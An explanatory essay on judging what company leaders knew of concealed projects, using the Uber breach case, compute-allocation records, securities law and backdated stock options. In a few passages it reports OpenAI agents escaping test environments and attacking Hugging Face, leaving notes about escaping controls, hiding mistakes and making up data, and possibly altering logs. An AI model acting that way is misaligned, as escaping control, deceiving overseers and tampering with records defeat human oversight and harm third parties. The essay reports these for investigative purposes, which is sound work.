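| Minutes of a meeting she attended | Somebody raised the subject in front of her | The wording may be vague, or she may have left the room |
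| An access log | Her account opened the file | An assistant, a preview window or a mail-sorting program may have opened it |
| A briefing sent to her | Somebody meant her to know | She may not have read it, and it may have been false |
| An email copied to her | The sender thought she might want to know, or wanted cover | She had little reason to read it |
| A calendar entry | Somebody planned a meeting | The meeting may not have happened, or may have dealt with something else |

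Instructions about what to leave out come first because they are evidence that a leader knew about the concealment as well as the project. If a chief executive writes "leave the pathogen run out of the board paper", it is hard to see how she could have been unaware of the run. Vaguer instructions are much weaker evidence, since "keep it high level" may be advice about style. Successive drafts can settle the question, because an executive who deleted a sentence about a failed test must have seen it.

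An executive's signature on a document does not prove that she read it. Investigators can compare when the file arrived with when she signed it. Signing 90 pages after four minutes suggests that she relied on the cover note, in which case the contents of the note are better evidence of what she knew. Being copied on an email can be even weaker evidence, because some employees copy in a superior mainly to protect themselves later. If such an email says "as we discussed", that is only the sender's claim that an earlier conversation took place, and the sender may have an interest in making it.

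The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A calendar entry headed "Unreviewed pathogen model: decide whether to tell the board" would be better evidence of knowledge than a signature on an annual budget.

### What Uber's two chief executives were told

A criminal case about the ride-hailing company Uber involved nearly all of these records. In 2014 a hacker took data about Uber's drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, began investigating the company's security. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, testified to the FTC on 4 November 2016. Ten days later hackers emailed him saying they had copied Uber's database. They had the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers and personal details of some 57 million riders and drivers.

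Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 2026).

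Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, heard about the breach within hours. An FBI agent's affidavit, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), gives the sequence. At about one in the morning on 15 November, Sullivan learned that the hackers might have the licence numbers, and he texted Kalanick soon afterwards. They then spoke by phone or video for about five minutes, and Kalanick replied in writing at 1:38. According to MPR News' *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach* (2020), Kalanick wanted to be certain what the hacker had and how sensitive it was, and to be confident that the hacker would treat the matter as a bug bounty. He added that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed".

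That reply is good evidence that Kalanick understood that an outsider might hold sensitive data and that Uber might pay him. His next words, "we need to document this very tightly", are less clear. He may have wanted a full record, which would be unusual for somebody planning a cover-up, or he may have wanted an agreement that stopped the hacker from talking. Daily Journal's *FBI agent details communication between Uber executives over breach* (2022) reports an agent's testimony that Kalanick asked Sullivan to document everything tightly, but this doesn't show which he meant.

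The published part of the reply does not mention the FTC either. Kalanick clearly knew of the breach, and Sullivan later told him that the hackers had signed the "contract", according to the Ninth Circuit. But the messages alone do not establish whether he knew that Uber's lawyers were answering the FTC's questions without having heard of the breach.

The Associated Press' *Uber's former chief security officer convicted over cover-up of 2016 data breach* (2022) reports that prosecutors charged no other Uber executive. At the sentencing in 2023, the judge, William Orrick, called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not faced charges. The prosecutor declined to answer, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. Kalanick had written a letter supporting Sullivan but never appeared at the trial.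 The judge's remark carries less weight than a finding would, because Kalanick was not a defendant and nobody had tested his side of the story. Sullivan argued on appeal that he could not have wilfully caused Uber's silence because he had told Kalanick, its chief executive, but the court rejected the argument in a footnote.

The evidence about Uber's other executives shows how a record made at the time can be wrong. An entry in the shared document that Sullivan's team used to track its work stated that he was communicating directly with the "A-Team", the chief executive's direct reports. An investigator who found only that entry might conclude that the whole top management knew. The FBI agent interviewed members of that group and concluded that only Kalanick and Sullivan had known the details. The entry was evidence of what the team believed, and that belief came from Sullivan. Craig Clark,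 an Uber lawyer who worked with the security team, testified that Sullivan had told them he was in touch with Kalanick and the others.

Salle Yoo, then Uber's general counsel, testified that neither Sullivan nor Kalanick told her about the breach and that she learned of it in September 2017, according to Courthouse News' *Former Uber general counsel testifies ex-security chief downplayed 2016 data breach*. The Ninth Circuit found that Sullivan had falsely told other employees he had informed her. The FBI agent noted some evidence that she had heard of a security incident by April 2017, but none that she knew what kind of attack it was or what the hackers had stolen. Her surprise in September is compatible with having heard of an incident without knowing those details.

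Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in September 2017 and asked Sullivan about the incident. Sullivan's staff drafted a summary, and he edited it before sending it on. The FBI agent compared the two versions, and more emerged at trial about what Khosrowshahi had not been told.

| Subject | The staff's draft, or what had happened | What Khosrowshahi received |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | Potentially all rider and driver data, unencrypted | "Some rider and driver data" |
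| Data taken | The hackers still had Uber's data when they made contact | No admission that they had taken any |
| Payment | Uber paid in December 2016 and identified the hackers in January 2017 | An account in which payment followed identification |
| Amount | $100,000, far above any earlier bounty | No figure |

Khosrowshahi opened the email, read it and forwarded it to lawyers working for a committee of Uber's board, but he still did not know the most important facts because the email left them out. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he took one sentence, about stalling the negotiation "until attribution could be established", to mean that Uber had paid only after learning the hacker's name. Anyone who found the email of 20 September without the earlier draft could have written that Uber's new chief executive knew about the breach for two months before he disclosed it. He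 did know about the intrusion, but he did not know about the theft.

He found out because the committee's lawyers had a different account. He hired an outside firm to establish which account was right, and by the time he disclosed the breach on 21 November, he had decided to dismiss Sullivan. On the stand he would say only that the email was "either incomplete or misleading", and that he didn't know which Sullivan had intended.

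Without a confession, prosecutors proved what Sullivan knew by comparing what he had learned with what he then approved. On the day the hackers wrote, the team recorded in its tracker that he had just testified "on this specific topic". In December 2016 he received draft answers to the FTC repeating that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since 2014. He praised Uber's "narrative" and mentioned no breach. The following April he read a draft letter asking the FTC to close its investigation and replied, "Letter looks ok to me. Thanks." Each reply was harmless by itself, but they became strong evidence once prosecutors could show that he knew of a recent theft of unencrypted data when he wrote them.

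The prosecution also had to prove that Sullivan knew the hackers had committed a serious crime. He said he believed the non-disclosure agreement made their access legitimate. The Ninth Circuit noted that he still called the hackers "unauthorized" in his email to Khosrowshahi a year later, and that an agreement meant to excuse the hack would have described it accurately. As a prosecutor, Sullivan had also signed a plea agreement in a hacking case, which stated that the maximum sentence was five years.

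Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had followed proper procedure and that Uber's new management was making him a scapegoat, according to Daily Journal's *Uber data breach trial closings focus on whether secrecy was justified* (2022). Sullivan had told the committee's lawyers that the legal department was responsible for decisions about disclosure. At his sentencing, where he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, he said he should have "fought for transparency".

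### The ignored warning at OpenAI

In 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*). They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DT Next, an Indian newspaper that carried the article at length, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

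The reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning was sent. The executives' reply also places this evidence high in the ranking, because someone who answers that the schedule comes first has read the message and understood that it asked them to slow down. "Ignored" in the headline is therefore slightly wrong. Replying is worse for whoever answered, because an unopened email would have left open whether they knew of the concern.

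The article's evidence is weaker on what happened next. The claim that OpenAI added no security protocols relies on the employees' account, since a message cannot show what the company did afterwards. The article doesn't identify the executives who replied. It reports employees saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

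The emails show that executives knew two employees thought the monitoring was inadequate. They do not show that anyone knew of the attack on Hugging Face, which had not happened yet. Knowing of this warning could support a finding of recklessness, depending on how specific it was and whether the executives believed it. Wilful blindness would be harder to show, because wanting to release a model on time is a different motive from wanting not to know.

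The employees' warning about monitoring makes it a little less likely that executives knew of the later events as they happened, because if the employees were right, OpenAI had fewer ways of noticing what its agents did. An accuser can still use the emails to argue that executives should have known.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company was committed to safety, took security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article quotes no denial that the emails exist. It discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, a claim OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason to check what the newspaper chose to emphasise, but a poor reason to think that its reporters invented messages.

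Better evidence may come from the courts. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state has sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it missed warnings before the attack. No court has yet tested the allegation. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, the complete exchange would show who received the emails and when, and whether anyone raised the matter again.

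### Testimony and the interests behind it

Sullivan's account of what Kalanick knew is interested testimony, since a man under investigation benefits from showing that his superior approved. In September 2017 he told the committee's lawyers that he had called Kalanick at once, that they talked regularly, and that Kalanick enjoyed the negotiation with the hackers, down to the dollar amounts, as Courthouse News reported from the lawyers' notes. The call records support the first part of this account. In the same interview, Sullivan also conceded that the breach was "too similar" to the one in 2014, which hurt his own position. Statements that hurt the speaker are usually more credible than those that help, so it helps to separate the two within a single interview.

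Co-operating witnesses have a different problem. Immunity removes their fear of prosecution, but they still want to look better than they were and to be useful to the people who granted it. Clark, who testified under an immunity deal, said it was "clear as day" in his mind that Sullivan had made a sentence in the hackers' agreement inaccurate by removing a word, according to Legal Dive. On cross-examination the defence presented documents showing that Clark had made the change himself. He admitted that he had given prosecutors and agents inaccurate information and said he had misremembered. That may be true, since people forget contract edits over the years, but his mistake moved responsibility from himself to the man on trial.

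Companies also co-operate with prosecutors, as Uber did under a non-prosecution agreement it signed in July 2022. Sidley's *White Collar* (2022) notes that the agreement's term ran until the court entered a final judgment against Sullivan. Prosecutors gave Uber credit because its new leaders had promptly investigated and disclosed the breach. They had done both, but the credit also gave Uber a reason to present the affair as the work of people who had left. If an AI company dismisses a head of research and then gives regulators an account of what she concealed, that account deserves caution for the same reason.

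The first thing to establish about anonymous sources is whether they saw what they describe. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five unnamed people who said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. An OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The five accounts would be strong evidence if each person had been in a room with directors, but little better than one account if all five had heard the story from the same colleague. People risk their jobs by talking to reporters, so anonymity is no sign of dishonesty, but it does let a source with a grudge avoid being asked about it.

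Denials need close reading because a narrow one can be true and still mislead. An executive who says "I was never briefed on Project Heron" may have read about it in an email. "The board was not informed" can be true even if three directors heard about the project over dinner, and the truth of "I was not aware of the incident at the time" depends on what time the speaker means. An investigator should follow up with a question that rules out such narrow answers, such as "When did you first hear, from anyone and by any means, that a team had trained a model without a review?" Lying in answer to that question is much riskier than giving a narrow denial. Spokespeople's statements deserve less weight, whether they confirm or deny knowledge, because a spokesperson normally has no first-hand knowledge and may be under legal advice to say little.

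Research on lie detection gives little support for judging a denial by watching the person who makes it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, pooled results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. People without special training or aids judged correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

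Dividing 47 by 39 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If an investigator initially thinks an executive is as likely to be lying as telling the truth, an impression that the executive is lying should raise the probability of lying from 50% to only about 55%. The same review found that people look more deceptive when they are strongly motivated to be believed, as both innocent and guilty chief executives are at a hearing.

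Interviewers do better when they hold documents and get a full account before revealing them. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, trainee police officers questioned 82 mock suspects. Some trainees had learned to ask for the suspect's full account before revealing the evidence, so that liars would contradict it. They correctly judged whether suspects were lying in about 85% of cases, against 56% for the other trainees. Mock suspects have little at stake and the experiment was small, so the exact figures may not carry over to interviews with executives. The method still makes sense, because an executive who is shown the copied email first learns which facts her story must fit.

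### When records are missing

A missing record counts against a leader only if an innocent leader's record would probably have survived. If a company deletes all chat messages after 30 days, the chief executive's messages from March will be gone by August whatever she knew, so their absence is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the company keeps all messages and only hers with the head of research are missing, their absence is much stronger evidence against her, provided she had control over them.

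Timing often matters more than the deletion itself. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general warned Altman to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). An employee who clears out old messages before such a letter may be tidying up, but once it arrives the company has to stop its routine deletions, and the loss of a relevant message needs an explanation. Even then, under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Investigators outside court need not be so strict, but they should also look for intent by asking who deleted the messages and what that person had just learned.

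Disappearing messages, which an app erases automatically after a set time, are weak evidence by themselves because many people use them for privacy. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff found the setting on the phones of some of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in 2026. The researchers dispute that they mishandled anything. The setting should carry the same weight on an executive's phone as on a researcher's. A change of habit is better evidence. If a chief executive used a private app to discuss one project and the company's own system for all the others, she should be able to explain why.

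Missing minutes are suspicious if a safety committee takes minutes at every meeting except the one held the day after a dangerous test result. If the committee never takes minutes, their absence shows poor governance but is not evidence about that result. Someone at the meeting nearly always writes to somebody afterwards, so those messages and participants' own notes can partly replace the minutes.

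Legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, also leaves gaps. In the Uber case the FBI agent could read part of an email to Sullivan but not most of the attached draft letter, because the company claimed privilege over it. Companies routinely claim privilege, so nobody should treat a blacked-out page as an admission.

Attempts to conceal something often create evidence of it. Sullivan's team recorded in its tracker that the story for the rest of Uber had to be "This investigation does not exist". That entry and the false promise in the hackers' agreement both became part of the case against him.

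### Logs that AI agents leave

AI companies now have a record that Uber didn't. When an employee gives a task to an AI agent, the system can store the exact instruction, the time, the account that gave it, and every command the agent then ran. If a manager typed "run the pathogen test again and don't post the result to the safety channel", the log would preserve her own words, whereas a human subordinate might remember them differently or protect her.

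Questions put to an AI assistant can be just as revealing. US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room. NDTV reports that a court filing alleges he had used an internal AI tool to find out which officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. An executive who asked such a tool in May whether a training run could lawfully skip a review would find it hard to claim in August that she had never considered the possibility.

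These logs have serious limits as evidence about people:

- An account is not a person. Several engineers may share one, and an agent may act under the account of someone who went home hours ago.
- Agents hand tasks to other agents, so the instruction nearest to the harm may have no human author. The investigator has to trace it back to the last person who gave one, and that person may have asked only for the work to be finished by Monday.
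- An agent's written reasons for an action may not be the real cause of it. OpenAI's systems have hidden mistakes and made up data, according to the New York Times report, so an agent's note that "the team lead approved this" needs the approval itself behind it.
- Agents can alter or delete records if they have access to them. Logs kept on a separate system that the agents cannot write to are far more reliable.

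According to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI wanted it to keep the notes its agent had left for itself about escaping its controls. Such notes may be the best account of what the agent did, but they are evidence of what an employee knew only if someone read them. The investigator also needs the notes' access logs to establish that.

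AI agents also make ordinary office records harder to interpret. An executive's AI assistant may open all 300 of her emails overnight and give her a ten-line summary in the morning. If one of those emails warned about an unreviewed model, the access log will show that her account opened it, even if she never saw the warning. Investigators therefore need the summary, and a company that doesn't keep it has lost the best evidence of what reached her.

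## Inferring knowledge from a project's size, staffing and timing

Even when no message mentions a project, an investigator can often find out what resources it used. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and people with rare skills for weeks or months, and somebody has to assign them. A chief executive who says she never heard of such a project may have to explain how her company used $43 million of compute on it without her knowing.

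### The argument from resources

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The project used resources of a certain size.
2. Only a particular person could approve that much.
3. Whoever asked for the resources told that person truthfully what they were for.
4. So that person knew of the project.

To illustrate the effect of size, suppose a company's chips each cost $2 an hour. A team manager can spend up to $500,000 without approval, the head of research can approve up to $10 million, and the chief executive must approve anything larger. A team wants chips for 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

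| Chips | Cost for 90 days | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $432,000 | The team's manager |
| 1,000 | $4.32 million | The head of research |
| 10,000 | $43.2 million | The chief executive |

A manager could hide the smallest run in a testing budget, but not the largest. The price hardly matters, because even at $1 an hour per chip, running 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost $21.6 million and the request would still go to the chief executive.

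An investigator should estimate the cost of only the concealed work, because including the rest can easily overstate the size of the hidden project. For example, a team might spend $43.2 million training an ordinary model that the whole company knows about, and then secretly retrain it on pathogen data with 100 chips for a week, at a cost of $33,600. The chief executive's approval of the large run is no evidence that she knew of the small one.

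The approval rule may not work as written, because companies often approve budgets and leave managers to divide them among projects. If the head of research controls 50,000 chips for the quarter, she may be able to lend 10,000 of them to a team without asking anyone. If the company already owns the chips, no supplier sends an invoice for $43.2 million, and the company instead bears the delay to other teams' work. The investigator should therefore look for whoever could assign chips that week, who may not be the person who signs large contracts. Rank is an imperfect guide to who that is. Palazzolo notes in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart that The Information last updated in July 2026, that some key people are not immediately at the top, such as Greg Brockman, who reports to Sam Altman and spends most of his time writing code.

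The weakest premise is that the approver was told the truth, because anyone hiding a project has a reason to lie about what the chips are for. But the lie has to be plausible for the size of the request. A competent approver would be puzzled by a request for 10,000 chips for 90 days of "maintenance", but not by one for "training the next model". A large hidden project needs a cover story about another large project, and an investigator can check whether that other project produced anything. If it didn't, the approver would normally have asked what happened to the money.

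Even a truthful request, like any signed paper, may have gone unread, and it could tell the approver only what it contained.

The whole chain of inference is less certain than any one step. If an investigator is 80% confident of each of the three premises, given the ones before it, and 80% confident that the approver took in what she read, the chain has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The probability that the approver knew of the project is at least that high, since she could have learned of it in some other way.

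### How closely AI leaders control compute

The second premise is stronger at a company where executives ration chips closely. The most detailed public reporting on this concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

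According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter. Teams could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the trouble started. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

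If this is right, some of OpenAI's most senior executives were deciding individual requests from a team of about 25 people. A hidden project that outgrew its budget would probably have reached them too, even if under a false description. The reports don't show how closely anyone checked what a team did with the chips it already had. They also don't show that Altman took part in these decisions, so they would be stronger evidence of what the head of research knew than of what the chief executive knew.

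The unkept promise is a test case for the argument, because it was a safety commitment. The people who set the quarterly budgets must have known roughly how much compute the team received. It is less certain that they knew this broke the promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. An executive could honestly have thought that the company was still on course to keep the promise. That became harder to believe in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team, unless the company meant to give the compute to other safety work.

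More recent interviews suggest that chips have stayed scarce. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about how to allocate it. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises a 2026 interview in which Brockman described only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work. OpenAI had also moved compute away from Sora, its video generator.

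A large run is harder to hide when chips are scarce, because the chips have to come from another team, which will complain about losing them. A chief executive might hear of the run from that team even if the people running it lied to her. But scarcity also gives every team a reason to describe its work in whatever terms win chips, so more of the descriptions that reach executives may be misleading.

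Brockman had an interest in stressing the shortage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treats a video in which he made a similar point as partly a justification for OpenAI's spending on data centres. These accounts all concern OpenAI, and other companies may allocate chips differently.

### What courts infer about a company's main business

In US law, the "core operations" inference is the idea that a company's senior officers know the facts critical to its main business. It usually comes up when shareholders sue executives for fraud. By law, judges must dismiss such a suit unless the shareholders set out facts at the start that create a "strong inference" that the executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were.

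In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) the Supreme Court held that such an inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". Tellabs made equipment for telephone networks, and its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had assured investors that demand for its two main products was strong. Shareholders alleged that the company's largest customer had halved its orders for one of them and that the company had not yet shipped any of the other.

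The case then went back to the appeal court, where Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated*, considered whether managers had innocently repeated false information from subordinates. He thought this "exceedingly unlikely" because the older product alone brought in more than half of the company's sales. The defendants argued that they had no motive, since they disclosed the truth within months and made no personal profit. Posner answered that Notebaert may have gambled that the situation would right itself before anyone found out.

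Posner contrasted this with a suit against the medical company Baxter, whose Brazilian subsidiary had committed fraud and tried to hide it from the parent company. The shareholders relied on five anonymous sources, and the court saw no other reason to think that the concealment had failed. In *Tellabs* there were 26 anonymous sources, many in jobs where they would have seen the facts for themselves. A small team that hides a pathogen model from headquarters is closer to the Baxter case, while a chief executive who misstates the test results of her company's best-selling model is closer to *Tellabs*.

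Later the same year, Gould (2008), in *South Ferry LP v. Killinger*, set out when an executive's position can count as evidence of knowledge. Shareholders of the bank Washington Mutual alleged that its chief executive, Kerry Killinger, and other officers had misled investors about computer systems that the bank needed to manage interest-rate risk. The trial judge had inferred from the officers' jobs that they knew of the problems. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for him to reconsider, without deciding whether they had known. Under its ruling, an executive's position matters in three situations:

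- It can count as one piece of evidence among others.
- It can be enough with specific signs that the executive had access to the information. In an earlier case against the software company Oracle, the chief executive had boasted, "We know exactly how much we have sold in the last hour".
- It can be enough by itself in rare cases where the fact was so prominent that it would be "absurd" to suggest that management didn't know.

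Gould's example of an absurd denial of knowledge involved Applied Signal, a company that got 80% of its revenue from two government agencies. Customers had ordered it to stop work worth between $18 million and $23 million. Ignorance was implausible because of the work's share of the company's business; the same sums would matter little at a much larger company. An investigator should likewise judge a project's compute as a share of the company's total. A run on 10,000 chips uses a fifth of the chips at a company with 50,000 and 1% at a company with a million.

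Brockman's remark about intense conversations resembles the Oracle boast but is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show who takes part in the conversations or how much detail they cover. A statement such as "I go through every large training run on Mondays" would be much closer to the Oracle boast.

Investigators should be careful about borrowing the *Tellabs* test. Judges apply it before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and they assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. Posner's ruling allowed the suit to continue but didn't establish that Notebaert had lied.

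The result of the test can also depend on whether a judge compares an accusation with each rival explanation separately or with all of them together. The Harvard Law Review's *"Strong Inference" Pleading Standard* (2007) illustrates this by adapting an example of Justice Antonin Scalia's, in which someone has stolen a jade falcon from a room that only three people could enter, and the owner sues one of them. The accusation is as compelling as the case against either of the others, but it has only a one in three chance of being true.

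Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that the chief executive knew about a hidden project, a 30% chance that staff lied to her, and a 30% chance that the request for chips went through without anyone reading it properly. Her knowing is the most probable single explanation, but she probably didn't know. Investigators should therefore compare the chance that a leader knew with the combined chance of all the innocent explanations. If the chief executive and the head of research could each have approved the chips, the approval shows that at least one of them agreed but not which.

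### Proof from a pattern: backdated stock options

Researchers have sometimes proved hidden conduct from patterns alone. The best example concerns stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A lower fixed price makes the option worth more, so a company can enrich its executives by recording the grant as if it had happened on an earlier date when the shares were cheaper.

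Researchers knew by the 1990s that share prices tended to rise after companies granted stock options to executives. In one early study of 620 grants, shares beat the market by an average of more than 2% over the next 50 trading days, as Heron and Lie recount in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* The study attributed this to executives arranging to receive options just before they expected good news. Another study found a similar rise after grants made on a fixed schedule and concluded that executives were timing the release of news. Both studies assumed that the recorded grant dates were genuine.

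Erik Lie tested that assumption in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), a study of 5,977 grants to chief executives. He found that share prices tended to fall, relative to what one would expect, before unscheduled grants and to rise afterwards. Part of this pattern came from movements of the whole market, which a chief executive can't foresee even if he knows what his own company will announce next month. Lie concluded that, unless executives had an extraordinary gift for forecasting, somebody had chosen at least some of the grant dates after the fact.

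Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common backdating was, using almost 40,000 grants at 7,774 companies. According to Accounting Today, their method assumes that, without manipulation, prices should rise after about half of the grants and fall after the other half. In a simplified example, if prices rose after 595 of 1,000 grants and fell after 405, the difference of 190 suggests that about 19% of the grants were manipulated.

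| Group | Estimated share backdated or otherwise manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants to top executives, 1996–2005 | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled grants at the market price | 18.9% |
| The same, before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| The same, from that date | 10.0% |
| The same, when the company reported them late | 19.9% |
| Companies that manipulated at least one grant | 29.2% |

On 29 August 2002 a new rule began requiring companies to report grants within two days, which left little time to look back for a day when the share price was low. The fall from 23% to 10% would be expected if backdating caused the pattern, but odd if executives were merely good at forecasting. Manipulation also remained common among grants that companies reported late. The work set off a wave of federal investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen*.

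The statistics showed that the practice was widespread, but they can't identify which 29.2% of companies did it or who knew about it. Even strong evidence against one company may not show who was responsible. If a company dated six grants in a row to the day of the month with the lowest share price, and each month had 21 trading days, the odds of this happening by luck would be about one in 86 million. Somebody clearly picked the dates, but it could have been the chief executive, the finance chief, a lawyer or an assistant following instructions. The executives who received the options may have thought the dates were genuine.

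An investigator with an AI company's compute records can look for a similar pattern. For example, a company might require a safety review for any run on 1,000 chips or more, and its records for a year might show 40 runs on 900 to 999 chips but only three on 1,000 to 1,099. That would suggest teams were keeping runs just small enough to avoid review. The pattern could be innocent if the company hands out chips in blocks of 960, or if teams chose smaller runs to save time, as the rule allows. Block size can't explain the clustering if it began in the month the rule took effect. But to show that an executive knew, the investigator would still have to establish that the executive had seen the list of runs or been told of the practice.

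### Staff moves and secrecy

People are harder to hide than chips, because they have managers, colleagues and previous jobs. A transfer usually leaves a record of who asked for it and who agreed. The transfer is good evidence when the person's skills don't fit the team's stated purpose. If two virologists join a team that maintains servers, whoever approved the move should have wondered why. If the chief executive chose them herself, she almost certainly knew that the project existed.

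Most transfers mean much less, since AI companies reorganise often. Palazzolo's *The Rising Guard at OpenAI* describes a period when OpenAI reorganised repeatedly and its upper management had become "a bit of a revolving door". When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, it reassigned the remaining staff. An investigator should compare a suspicious transfer with others in the same quarter and check whether it followed the usual procedure.

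Small teams are also easy to overlook. OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, according to Palazzolo's chart, so a team of 25 would be about one employee in 180. A small team also no longer implies a small project. Brockman told Kim that people say they work two to three times faster with AI coding tools. If that is right, a project that once needed 30 engineers might now need 10 to 15, and one that agents carry out might need hardly anyone. An executive who judged projects' importance by headcount could fail to notice a large one.

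Code names, locked channels and separate offices are ordinary at AI companies, so who is shut out matters more than the secrecy itself. Protecting a design from competitors is a reason to exclude most engineers, but not the people who review its safety. If 80 engineers can open a project's files and the three safety reviewers can't, commercial secrecy is a poor explanation. There may still be an innocent one, such as somebody copying an access list from before the reviewers joined.

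Tight secrecy can also be evidence that a leader did not know, because staff who hid a project from everyone outside the team may have hidden it from her too. The investigator has to find out who set the restrictions and whether she was on the access list. An executive who approved special restrictions for one project at least knew that it existed, and she should be able to say what reason she was given for them.

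### Public statements, sudden stops and departures

A leader who knows of a hidden project may change how she talks in public. Suppose a chief executive says for two years that "every model we train goes through a safety review", then begins saying "every model we release" a month after a team skips the review. The change is suspicious because the new wording would be true when the old wording no longer was. But a lawyer may have noticed that the old claim had never been accurate, or a press officer may have shortened a speech. Earlier drafts usually show who made the change, and the investigator can then ask what that person had just heard.

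If the chief executive keeps making the old claim, she may be lying or she may not know about the skipped review, and the statement alone isn't enough to tell which. It would be stronger evidence that she knew if the subject were as central to the company as the two products were to Tellabs, because she would then be less likely to be repeating something she never checked.

Stopping a project often takes authority, so a sudden stop can be better evidence of knowledge than the start. If an executive orders a team to shut down a run, she knows of the run by that date. But she may have found out that morning and acted properly. Any delay between learning of the run and ordering the stop counts against her, and the date of the stop shows only when that delay ended. The team may also have stopped on its own after hearing that auditors were coming.

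Projects stop for many other reasons, such as a model performing badly or a product launch needing the chips. Where a company resets compute budgets every quarter, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI did, many projects will end around the same dates. A stop in the middle of a quarter, two days before an audit and with no poor results on record, is much harder to explain innocently.

A resignation is weak evidence of any particular secret at a company that people often leave, though outsiders often read departures as a sign that something is wrong. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had lost its vice president of consumer product and John Schulman, whose exit left three of the eleven founders at the company, while Brockman was going on sabbatical. If at least one senior person leaves in 90% of the quarters when a company has a hidden project and in 80% of the others, a quarter with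 a departure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which barely changes the odds. Even a departure strongly linked to a hidden project would mainly show what the person who left believed, which the leaders who stayed may not have known. If a project lost its compute in a budget dispute and its leader resigned the same week, the two events are not independent evidence, because the dispute may have caused both.

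Statements by departing staff are more useful. Leike complained publicly about compute and about safety giving way to products, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. Both were complaining about the company's priorities, and neither alleged a secret project.

The silence of other departing staff was even less informative at the time. According to Kahn, OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to claw back vested equity from former staff who criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. The argument from resources can't show whether he knew, because a contract clause needs no chips or budget.

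## What OpenAI knew, and when, about its agents' hidden activity in 2026

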